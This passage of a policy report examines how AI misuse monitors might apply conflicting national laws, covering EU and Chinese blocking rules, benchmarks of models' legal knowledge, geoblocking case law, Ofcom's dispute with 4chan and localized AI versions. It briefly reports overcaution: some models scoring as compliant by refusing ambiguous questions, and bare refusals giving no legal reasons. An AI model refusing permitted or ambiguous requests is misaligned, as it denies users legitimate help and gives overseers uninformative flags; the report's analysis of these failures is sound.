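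The EU has been slower to use the statute in a more recent dispute. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that the order bars Americans from providing services to the court and exposes others, including technology companies, to sanctions. Some services are exempt, and providers have six months to wind down the rest. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urges the Commission to activate the Blocking Statute before the temporary licence expires. Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, the responsible commissioner would not say whether the Commission would do so. Until the Commission acts,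 a European AI company that stops serving the court out of fear of American penalties does not breach the statute.

### China's blocking rules

China borrowed from the European model in its 2021 Blocking Rules but first issued an order under them on 2 May 2026. The United States had sanctioned five Chinese refineries for allegedly buying Iranian oil. China's commerce ministry ordered that nobody recognise, enforce or observe those sanctions, as Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports. The order binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). An international bank's Chinese subsidiary therefore risks a fine and a damages claim in China if it closes a refinery's account to satisfy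 Washington, and the bank risks American penalties if the account stays open.

Decree 835 goes further because it covers foreign legal measures of any kind, not only sanctions. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes its first use, in May 2026. The European Commission was investigating whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies, and had reportedly demanded records held by banks in China. The Chinese authorities prohibited everyone in China from assisting. They used the decree against EU subsidy investigations again on 19 August, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026). Such an order could also apply to an AI provider whose staff in China pass a user's records to a foreign regulator, so reporting misuse may be as legally risky as blocking it.

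Companies can also sue. Morrison Foerster describes two pending cases in which Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, seeks about $40 million from the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks. The banks had handled Haiyue's payment to a Hong Kong supplier that the United States later sanctioned, and they froze the money or turned it over to the US Treasury. Haiyue was never sanctioned. It relies on principles behind China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, which lets Chinese companies claim damages from those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them.

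*US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 three US agencies warned companies about six Chinese decrees, including rules that punish compliance with American sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that the measures were defensive and that companies operating lawfully in China had nothing to worry about, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). This offers little reassurance to a company that must break American law to operate lawfully in China. The risk is probably uneven, though. In *China expands anti-sanctions toolkit, raising risks for foreign firms* (2026), a report carried by Dominican Republic Post, Hanscom Smith of Yale told Al Jazeera that such rules are partly signals and that China won't necessarily apply them uniformly.

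Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026) suggests that companies caught in these conflicts apply to China's commerce ministry for an exemption or to the US Treasury for a licence. Either way, an official has to decide, and the Chinese ministry normally has 30 days to do so. A monitor that has to allow or block a request within seconds can't wait that long. When no exemption arrives, the company has to choose which law to break. It will probably obey the state that can hurt it more, which is sensible for the business but doesn't settle which state had the better claim to define misuse.

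### Who can claim the police contractor's request

In the running case, country A has the strongest claim over the contractor, who works there and whose software will run on police machines there. B's claim is weak if the connection merely passes through its territory, but stronger if the passengers include residents of B who are harmed there as a result. C can regulate the provider as one of its own companies, and the passengers' home states might claim jurisdiction over the act because it targets their citizens.

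The four rules give different answers. If the monitor applies the strictest law, it blocks the request, because B forbids it. If it blocks only what all the states forbid, it allows the request, because A doesn't forbid it. It also allows the request under local law. Under home law, the answer depends on C's law, which the case doesn't specify.

If B were an EU member, the AI Act would probably not cover the contractor's use merely because the connection ran through B, since the contractor is in A and the police use the output there. The provider might have duties under the Act if it sold its agent in the EU. The contractor's position would change if A's police sent the flags to border officers in B, who used them to stop passengers, because the output would then be used in the EU. A might still argue that an exception for national security or police cooperation applied.

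Suppose B's law also applies to the provider, and A orders it to finish the software and makes it an offence to refuse because of a foreign law. A provider with no staff or money in A could refuse at little risk, but one with an office there would put its employees in danger. If A's offence covered only refusals based on foreign law, the provider would have a better defence by banning the contractor under a usage policy it applied to every customer. That defence would be much harder to prove if a reviewer had written "illegal in B" in the case file.

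## Whether a model can tell which law applies and what it says

A monitor can apply a definition of misuse based on national law only if it can work out what that law says. If the definition depends on local law, the monitor must also work out where the user is. Monitors are usually language models, so tests of language models on national law give some idea of how well a monitor could do. This evidence is indirect because most of the tests examine models that answer users, not models that monitor other models.

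### Guessing the country from the language

A provider can usually estimate a user's location from a network address and account details. A monitor that reads only the text lacks this information and might infer the location from the language of the request. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested whether chatbots rely on language in this way. They wrote 60 short prompts on legal and administrative topics, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. They gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four American and three Chinese. Each model answered under three conditions: with no added instructions, with a request to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. An annotator then recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

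The prompt's language affected which country's rules the models assumed much more than the developer's country did. With no added instructions, the American models assumed Chinese rules in 42.9% of their answers to prompts in Chinese and 0.4% of their answers to prompts in English. Most answers to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general. When the instructions required a single answer, the seven models together assumed the American system for 74.5% of English prompts and the Chinese system for 53.3% of Chinese prompts. Under that instruction, the Chinese models assumed American rules for English prompts more often than the American models did (81.1% against 69.6%).

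Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers. A monitor is closer to the single-answer condition because it must reach a verdict and usually can't question the user. If it inferred the country from the user's language, it could judge a Chinese speaker in Canada by Chinese law.

The prompts were bare topics, though, and a real conversation often mentions a city, a currency or a government office, so the percentages don't estimate how often a monitor would get the country wrong. They are still a good reason for the provider to tell the monitor where the user probably is.

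### Knowing the law once the country is settled

A monitor that has identified the right country also needs to know that country's law. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know how the law differs between China, California and Germany. Its 6,149 questions cover 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, and apply the three legal systems to the same facts. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and in Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent.

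The easiest questions name one country, and the model must give the outcome there. In the hardest, the model must match each of three countries to an outcome from a list, and it gets credit only if all three matches are right.

| Model | Correct when the question names one country (%) | Correct when matching outcomes to all three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 71.8 |
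| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 30.4 |

Most of these models can pick the right outcome for a named country but have trouble keeping three countries' rules apart. Yang and colleagues kept a test question only if three language models independently agreed on the answer, and legal professionals then reviewed it. That filter removes questions that models find hard, so it probably inflates the scores for named countries. It also makes the low matching scores puzzling. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that had to agree on every answer, yet the later GPT-5.6 got fewer than half of the matching questions right. The format of the matching task may explain some of the failures.

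The models were also poor at citing the provisions behind their answers. On questions about a single country, GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini and Qwen scored between 46 and 61 out of 100 on a measure that falls when a citation is wrong or missing. A reviewer who has to defend a ban on legal grounds needs the provision as well as the verdict.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, found larger problems with citations in older models. They turned 100 requests for legal advice on Reddit into short scenarios about housing, work, family, crime and traffic, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to answer the question, cite a provision and summarise it. Two lawyers compared the 900 responses with the law and found errors in 45% of responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.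 Some errors were small, such as a reference to the neighbouring subsection, but serious errors appeared in 24% of responses for Los Angeles, 37% for London and 46% for Sydney.

All three cities have laws in English and plenty of legal writing online, so models may do worse on smaller countries. There are already signs of this in the Sydney results, where the models got the state's tenancy statute wrong all 32 times they cited it, compared with 39% of their references to Australia's national employment statute.

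Curran and colleagues, who put each question to each model ten times, also found that the more often a model repeated an answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to contain an error. A monitor could run a legal question several times and send the case to a person if the answers differ.

### Recognising a request that breaks the law

A model that can answer a legal question may still fail to notice that a request would break the law. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 5,747 requests for help with crimes. The requests are based on court judgments from China and the United States and cover 269 offences. One request, from a Chinese case, concerns smuggling rice. Another model judged whether each reply gave unlawful help.

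GPT-4o avoided helping in about 57% of cases from each country, and most of the other models did so in less than 75%. The two sets come from different court cases, so they don't show how a model treats the same act under two laws. A model can also refuse without identifying the legal risk. Llama 3.1 avoided helping in 83% of the Chinese cases but identified the right kind of legal risk in only 0.1% of them, because it mostly gave a brief refusal with no reasons. If a monitor behaved like this, a reviewer couldn't tell from its flags whose law the user had broken.

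The models also did better on violent crimes than on non-violent ones. In both countries' sets, they gave safe replies to fewer than 60% of requests about drugs, smuggling, illegal gambling and disorderly conduct. A model's general caution is therefore weakest on some of the subjects where national laws vary most, such as drugs and gambling.

These requests made the crime fairly plain. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a local problem that appears only as a passing detail in an ordinary request. Native speakers in ten countries, including the United States, India, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, helped select the scenarios. One category covers legal traps, such as laws on blasphemy, photography and insulting the monarch. On average, ten leading models pointed out the legal problem in 56.3% of the scenarios in this category.

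The full set of scenarios also covers etiquette and taboos. On this set, the same ten models recognised 83.2% of the problems when asked about them directly in a short question, but only 49.9% when the problems came up within a longer task. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored about the same on the direct questions (84.9% and 83.9%), but on the longer tasks GPT-5.4 scored 64.4% and Grok 4.20 scored 25.4%. A provider that compared them only on the direct questions would miss this difference.

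The two kinds of prompt also differ in length and framing, so the hiding may not explain the whole drop. A monitor told to look for violations would probably do better than a chatbot whose main job is to complete the task.

Using a model made for each country does not appear to solve the problem. Choi and colleagues tested 27 such models on their own countries. The best, South Korea's EXAONE, detected 30% of the embedded problems, and several detected none. Larger models did better, but none came close to the best general models.

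### Where Chinese and other models differ

The evidence that Chinese models know Chinese law best is weak. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about safety-related law in mainland China and Hong Kong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 80.5%, just ahead of GPT-4o with 80.3% and DeepSeek-V3 with 79.7%. The average was 68.8%. These scores combine two very different legal systems, so a model could be strong in one and weak in the other.

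China's rules on AI-generated content allow a sharper comparison because they cover political speech. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese and judged whether the answers broke those rules. Claude 4.5 complied in 98.3% of cases, Qwen3 in 98.0% and GPT-5.1 in 95.7%. On average, Chinese models complied more often than the others in every category. The gap was widest on questions about China's constitution and socialist core values and narrower on commercial matters.

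Models from different countries therefore agree most where those countries' laws probably agree too. They disagree on political content, where a cross-border monitor would most need to tell one country's rules from another's. Some models scored high on compliance because they refused sensitive or ambiguous questions, which a generally cautious model would do under any law, so the high scores don't prove that the models know the rules.

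The next table gives the highest published score for an American and a Chinese model on each test, in per cent.

| Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outcomes to China, California and Germany | Claude Opus 4.8: 86.9 | Qwen3.7-Max: 71.8 |
| Safety-related law of mainland China and Hong Kong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 80.5 | DeepSeek-V3: 79.7 |
| Complying with China's content rules | Claude 4.5: 98.3 | Qwen3: 98.0 |
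| Noticing legal traps in ten countries | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 82.4 | Qwen3.5-397B: 74.4 |
| Not helping with crimes, Chinese cases | Llama 3.1: 82.7 | Qwen3: 76.1 |
| Not helping with crimes, US cases | Llama 3.1: 84.9 | DeepSeek-V3: 59.2 |

The best American model outscores the best Chinese model on every test, though by less than a percentage point on the two that cover only Chinese law. Models from the same country often differ by more than these two do. On the legal traps, for instance, the American models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick scored 82.4% and 8.7%. A developer's nationality therefore doesn't reliably predict whether its model can apply a given country's law.

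### What a test score leaves out

Researchers often use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark thousands of them. These questions usually supply the relevant facts and list the right answer among a few options. But in live traffic, a monitor first has to notice that a request raises a legal issue. The facts may be spread over a long conversation, and the user may lie about them. Often nobody can tell from the log whether a request is legal, for instance when that depends on a licence. A test that always has one correct option doesn't measure whether a monitor recognises such cases. Violations are also much rarer in real traffic than in most tests, so a larger share of the monitor's flags will be false.

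Even changing the question format can change how the models rank. When Cao and colleagues also asked 1,106 open questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from fourth place to first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from first to third. People checked a sample of the multiple-choice questions that language models had written and found 89.8% correct, so some of the tested models' apparent mistakes may have been errors in the test.

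Most of the models tested are old by the standards of the field. *Place Matters* used models from late 2024, *SafeLawBench* used models from 2023 to early 2025, and *CrossLex* used models from as late as July 2026. The leading companies have released stronger ones since. The near-perfect scores for named countries in *CrossLex* suggest that the older studies understate what today's models know about major legal systems. Better models may also improve on the weak citations, but they still can't infer a user's location from a request that gives no sign of it.

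### Giving the monitor the rule in writing

A provider can give the monitor the rule along with the request instead of relying on the model's training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models released in October 2025, works this way. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language. The model receives the policy and the content together, then returns a classification and its reasoning.

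A conventional classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so adding a rule usually requires retraining. If a classifier reads its policy at run time, the developer only has to edit the policy's text. A provider could in principle keep one policy for each country and load the one that applies to the user.

*Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to legislation. It defines a checker that takes content and a set of legal norms, works out which norms apply, and outputs "prohibited" or "permitted". For test material, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write 2,696 scenarios from individual provisions of the EU's AI Act and its data protection regulation, the GDPR. The model wrote one permitted scenario and one prohibited one for each provision.

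They then trained a small model on half of the scenarios and report average accuracy gains of 10.45% for the AI Act and 11.85% for the GDPR. DeepSeek-V3.1 also supplied the reasoning used in training, so part of the gain may come from the small model learning how DeepSeek writes such cases.

Strong models can apply a foreign legal text when it is provided to them. In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues attached the full Chinese constitution to their questions and told models to base their answers on it. A judge model checked whether each answer applied the relevant principles, and a refusal alone did not count. GPT-5.1 scored 100%, the same as China's GLM-4.7, and Claude 4.5 scored 93%. Weaker models did badly wherever they came from, with Llama 3.1 70B scoring 39% and DeepSeek-7B 30%.

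Access to the text helped less in *CrossLex*. When Yang and colleagues retrieved relevant provisions and gave them to the models, the models chose answers better in some settings, but their combined score for correct answers and correct citations rose only a little. The models still had to match each provision to the right country's outcome.

Written rules also leave borderline cases, and worked examples help with these. Cui and colleagues used language models to mark the answers in their study, which is close to what a monitor does, and compared the marks with the majority view of three legal experts on 249 questions. One small model on its own agreed with the experts 94.4% of the time, but the published rates imply that it caught only 13 of 22 violations. After it received lessons drawn from 50 expert corrections, it caught 18, and a vote among three models with such lessons caught 21.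 The experts also disagreed among themselves at times, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

None of this shows whether a classifier changes its verdicts correctly when a provider swaps one country's policy for another's. Hu and colleagues' scenarios cover only EU law, and Cui and colleagues' questions cover only Chinese rules. A direct test would run the same requests under two national policies and separately score the requests on which the policies disagree. If the verdicts on those requests stayed the same, the classifier would be applying what it had learned in training instead of the policy it was given. Several models had trouble matching outcomes to countries, which is a good reason to run this test before relying on country-specific policies.

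### When the monitor has the wrong country

Even a monitor that applies every policy perfectly will make mistakes if it loads the wrong one. Suppose users make 100,000 requests for an act that is illegal in country A and legal in country B. Users in A make 10,000 of these requests, and users in B make 90,000. The monitor always recognises the act and knows both laws, but it gets the user's country right only 95% of the time.

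It correctly flags 9,500 of the requests from A and misses the other 500. It also places 5% of the users in B in A by mistake, which produces 4,500 wrong flags. Of the 14,000 flags in total, 32% are therefore false. Small improvements in location make a large difference:

| Location right | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are false | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
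| 95% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 32% | 500 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% | 100 |

The calculation assumes that location errors are random, but people in A who know the act is illegal have a reason to connect through B. As more of them do so, the monitor misses more violations, while the number of wrong flags against people in B stays about the same.

A mistake about the law can do more damage than a mistake about where one user is, because the monitor applies it to everyone in that country. If the policy for B wrongly listed the act as illegal, the monitor would flag all 100,000 requests, 90,000 of them falsely. If the policy for A wrongly listed it as legal, a monitor with perfect location data would miss all 10,000 violations. A lawyer could find either mistake by checking one document, whereas finding location errors requires checking each user.

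In the police contractor's case, a monitor that relied on the network address would load B's policy instead of A's. If it flagged the request, the case file would record a breach of B's law by someone who may never have been subject to it, even if the provider had good grounds for a ban under its own usage policy.

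## Illegal speech: what content moderation shows

Social networks had to apply conflicting national laws to a single worldwide service long before AI companies did. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. Large networks such as Facebook generally handle these conflicts in two steps. Moderators first check a post against the company's worldwide rules and remove it everywhere if it breaks them. If the post passes but a court, a government or a private person complains that it breaks local law, the company's lawyers review the complaint. If they accept it, the company blocks the post in that country only.

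Geoblocking software checks the network address of each person who tries to open a post and shows a notice instead to anyone who appears to be in a country where the post is blocked. When OpenAI handles complaints in the EU, it also checks content against its own terms before checking it against the law.

This order affects what the companies' statistics measure. Platforms publish counts of the posts they restrict under local law, but they normally count a post that breaks both the law and their own rules as a breach of the rules. The counts therefore mostly cover speech that a state forbids and the company would have allowed. They are a better measure of how often governments and companies disagree than of how much illegal speech there is.

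Governments can also report a post as a breach of the company's rules instead of as a crime, which might get it removed when their own law would not. Europol, the EU's police agency, has a unit that refers terrorist material to platforms this way and leaves the decision to them. If the company agrees, it removes the post worldwide without a court ruling. Few people object when the post recruits for a terrorist group, but a government could try the same method on a critic. An AI provider with a loosely worded usage policy could receive similar referrals about its users.

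### Orders to remove content everywhere

A post geoblocked in one country stays visible in every other. People in the blocked country can also reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server in another country. Some authorities have therefore demanded removal worldwide.

In 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, ordered Google to apply the "right to be forgotten" to every version of its search engine. This right lets people have certain links removed from search results for their name. Google removed the links from its European versions and offered to hide them from anyone searching from the person's own country, but CNIL fined it €100,000. In *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17), decided in September 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law did not require worldwide removal, partly because many other countries do not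 recognise the right. Google had to remove the links from its versions for all EU states and prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users in the EU from finding them through other versions. But the court added that EU law did not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

Nine days later the court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (C-18/18). A Facebook user had called an Austrian Green politician a "corrupt oaf". Austrian courts found the post unlawful, and Facebook had blocked it only in Austria. The court held that the EU's e-commerce directive allows a national court to order removal worldwide, within the limits of international law, but did not specify those limits.

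Under the judgment, a court can also order a platform to remove copies of an unlawful post and other posts with essentially the same message, provided the platform can find them with automated tools and does not have to assess them itself. Such an order could require software to search for a named politician together with a particular insult. A court cannot order the platform to stop all defamation of her, because the platform would then have to make a legal assessment of each new post. AI monitors can now attempt such assessments, but the error rates in tests of models on national law are a good reason to leave them to the courts.

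Australia tested the same question in 2024, after a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove videos of the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, but the commissioner objected that Australians could still watch them through VPNs. A federal court ordered X to hide the videos worldwide, but after a few weeks Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the order. The law required X to take all reasonable steps to keep Australians from seeing the videos. Kennett held that worldwide removal was not a reasonable step because it would let the regulator decide what people in other countries could see. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

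The case for worldwide removal is strongest when the harm doesn't depend on where the viewers are. A stolen nude photograph hurts the person in it even if only foreigners see it. The case is much weaker for an insult to a ruler, since any state could make the same demand and the most restrictive speech law would then apply to everyone.

### The Anne Frank ruling

The Court of Justice returned to geoblocking in a copyright case on 9 July 2026. Parts of Anne Frank's diary manuscripts remain under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037, but the copyright has expired in Belgium and many other countries. In 2021 the Anne Frank Foundation and two scholarly bodies put a free edition online through a Belgian association. The site blocked visitors from the Netherlands and required all others to declare that they were in a country where the work was out of copyright. The Anne Frank Fund, which owns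 the copyright, sued in the Netherlands, arguing that Dutch readers could get past the block with a VPN.

The CJEU's judgment in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026) holds that a publisher in this position must use an "effective" technological measure to keep out readers in the country where copyright survives. Geoblocking qualifies if it is "state of the art", even though a VPN can defeat it. The court reasoned that effectiveness need not be absolute, because if the possibility of a VPN made every block inadequate, the Fund could in practice keep the work offline in Belgium, where it has no rights. The court also found that stricter measures, such as password-protected subscriptions, would probably restrict free access too much for readers in other countries.

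The green box did not count as effective because it depends entirely on the visitor's honesty. The CJEU's press release, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), confirms that the publisher, not the VPN company, is responsible if a block is inadequate. The Dutch courts still have to decide whether this site's block was state of the art.

The ruling lets two countries keep different laws even though some readers will get around the block. But it concerns copyright, where a Dutch reader with a VPN does little damage, and the court said only that circumvention is not decisive "in itself and in all circumstances". A court could weigh the interests differently if circumvention endangered someone. The British regulator Ofcom has nevertheless accepted a similar result in a much more serious case. Bennett (2026), in *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*, reports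 that Ofcom said it could not act further against a pro-suicide forum that had blocked most British users, although people could still reach it by VPN.

### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously, has refused to take even that step. Britain's Online Safety Act covers foreign services that have a significant number of British users or target the British market, and some that pose a serious risk to people in Britain, according to Akinyemi and Leiu in *4chan Challenges Ofcom’s Jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act*. 4chan has no staff or equipment in Britain. But Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reports that Ofcom relied on what 4chan had told advertisers, which was that it had over 20 million visitors a month and that more than 7% of its users were British.

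In April 2025 Ofcom asked for 4chan's written assessment of the risk of illegal content on its site, and it later asked for the company's worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists the penalties that followed:

| Date | Breach | Fine | Further penalty per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not answering two requests for information | £20,000 | £100 |
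| March 2026 | No effective age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
| March 2026 | No adequate assessment of the risk of illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
| March 2026 | Terms of service that did not explain how 4chan protects users from illegal content | £20,000 | £100 |

The daily penalties had time limits, and the October one reached £6,000. All the fines concern safety systems and paperwork rather than particular posts, so the dispute is less directly about speech than either side suggests in its slogans, although age checks do restrict who can read the site.

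4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, they argued that the British law violates constitutional protections of free speech, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches, and that a US statute shields platforms from liability for what users post. They also argued that Ofcom's emailed notices had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had bypassed the treaty procedure for serving them.

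Ofcom holds that a service with British users must follow British law wherever its owner is based. City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* quotes Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, comparing 4chan to a foreign company selling unsafe toys to British children. Ofcom can also point out that it isn't asking for worldwide censorship. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

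4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replies that Britain may order its own internet companies to block the site but cannot make an American company help. The toy comparison is a partly convincing answer to him, since 4chan used its British audience to attract advertisers. It is less convincing for a site that makes no effort to reach British users, because a website is available in Britain unless its owner blocks access, whereas a toy has to be shipped there.

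Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom is immune because it is part of a foreign state (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). An exception for commercial activity did not apply because Ofcom was acting as a regulator. He did not decide whether its demands violated anyone's rights. He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" and could raise their objections if Ofcom ever tried to collect its fines in the United States.

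They would have a good chance of succeeding. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge's remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and do not have to enforce foreign penalties. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that Ofcom might have to accept that it could not recover the money if foreign courts got in the way. Companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act. Four of the sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing, according to a news report reproduced in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

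If a company doesn't pay its fines, Ofcom can ask a British court to make internet providers block its site, or to make payment and advertising companies withdraw their services. Most companies comply before then. Byrne says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused. Companies with offices in Britain are least able to resist. *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 30 October the High Court rejected a challenge to Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation. A large AI provider with staff in London would be in the same position as Meta.

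### American bills against foreign speech rules

Members of Congress have proposed to strengthen the protection that Contreras described. Representative Michael Rulli introduced the GRANITE Act in the House on 27 August 2026, and the Senate has a version too. According to *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson, 2026), the bill would bar American courts from enforcing foreign judgments, fines or orders based on censorship laws that conflict with the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. Americans who received such orders could sue the foreign agency for a ruling that the order was unenforceable, but not for damages. This would allow the kind of suit that sovereign immunity prevented 4chan from pursuing.

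R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* presents the bill as an extension of a 2010 law, which passed unanimously and bars enforcement of foreign defamation judgments that fail First Amendment standards. NetChoice, a technology industry group that supports the bill, argues that fear of foreign judgments leads platforms to remove too much content, including speech that is lawful at home. Inserra (2026), in *The GRANITE Act*, says the bill would protect Americans' speech regardless of political viewpoint.

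Other members want to penalise the officials themselves. A bill described in Congress Docket's *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025* would bar or deport foreign nationals involved in conduct that would have violated the First Amendment in the United States. A House committee reported the bill to the full House in April 2026.

GRANITE would probably help small sites most. Alexandersson points out that most large social networks have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, and that EU authorities could still fine those subsidiaries. Unlike the EU's blocking statute, the bill as he describes it doesn't stop a company from complying with foreign law voluntarily, so a company that wants to keep its European customers could still change its rules for everyone. The bill also wouldn't help people harmed in Britain, who would have to rely on British courts and blocking orders.

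### Local versions of AI models

AI companies have begun to combine global rules with local restrictions in much the same way. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets red lines for all the company's deployments, including those it builds with governments. Its models may not enable harms such as persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI makes further commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Local versions may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI must also identify anything it adds. The first pilot is a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

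Telling users about omissions is better than silent censorship, because a reader who knows something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But the commitment on omissions is in tension with the one on facts. An account of a protest that leaves out the deaths has a different balance even if a notice says the law required a cut. A government could also forbid the notice, and OpenAI would then have to choose between obeying the law and keeping its promise.

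The United Arab Emirates may provide a harder test than Estonia. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version for the UAE's government, possibly with content restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country and would tell users when local law restricted an answer. OpenAI's red lines would also apply to the government's version, but its promises about facts and omissions might not, because it makes them for consumer products. It would matter a great deal whether civil servants using the government's version knew which answers had been adjusted.

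China regulates the content of AI answers directly. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite people to overthrow the state. A provider that finds illegal output has to stop it, adjust the model through further training and report it to the authorities, who can also block foreign services that break the rules. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions on a list it must not answer and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The second target limits over-blocking, though only for questions that the authorities consider acceptable.

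Restrictions that a company trains into a model can spread abroad. When a Chinese developer releases such a model for download, people in Brazil or Kenya may get answers shaped by Chinese speech law without being told. A geoblock can instead restrict too few people, because those inside the country can get around it.

In January 2026, xAI combined global and local rules for its chatbot Grok after people had used it to make sexualised images from photographs of real women and children. X said Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for users in any country. It also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever that was illegal. The geoblock gives the person in the picture little protection, because a user in a country that allows such images can still make one of a woman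 in London and send it to her colleagues.

### Whether geoblocking suits an AI system

A social network keeps control of a post after someone publishes it, and can check a person's location each time they open it. An AI provider can usually check the user's location only once, when they make the request. After that, the user has the text, picture or program and can take it anywhere.

| What the service supplies | When the provider can check location | Who is mainly harmed | Whether blocking by country helps |
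|---|---|---|---|
| A post on a social network | Each time somebody opens it | Depends on the post | Yes, for most readers |
| An answer on a banned political subject | When the user asks | According to the state, the reader or public order | Yes, unless the user has a VPN or another source |
| A fake sexual image | When the user asks | The person shown, wherever she is | Very little |
| Software for tracking people | When the user asks | The people tracked | Very little |

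The difference matters most when one copy is enough to do the harm. Suppose 1,000 people in a country try to get forbidden material and a geoblock stops 950 of them. If the material is a political article, the state has achieved most of what it wanted. If it is a fake sexual image of a classmate, the 50 who got through can send it to the other 950 within minutes.

AI providers also have a harder time locating people. When a business builds a chatbot on another company's model, the provider may see the address of the business's server but not those of its customers. Once a company releases a model for download, it cannot check users' locations at all. Albergotti notes that users under strict censorship may turn to models they can run themselves.

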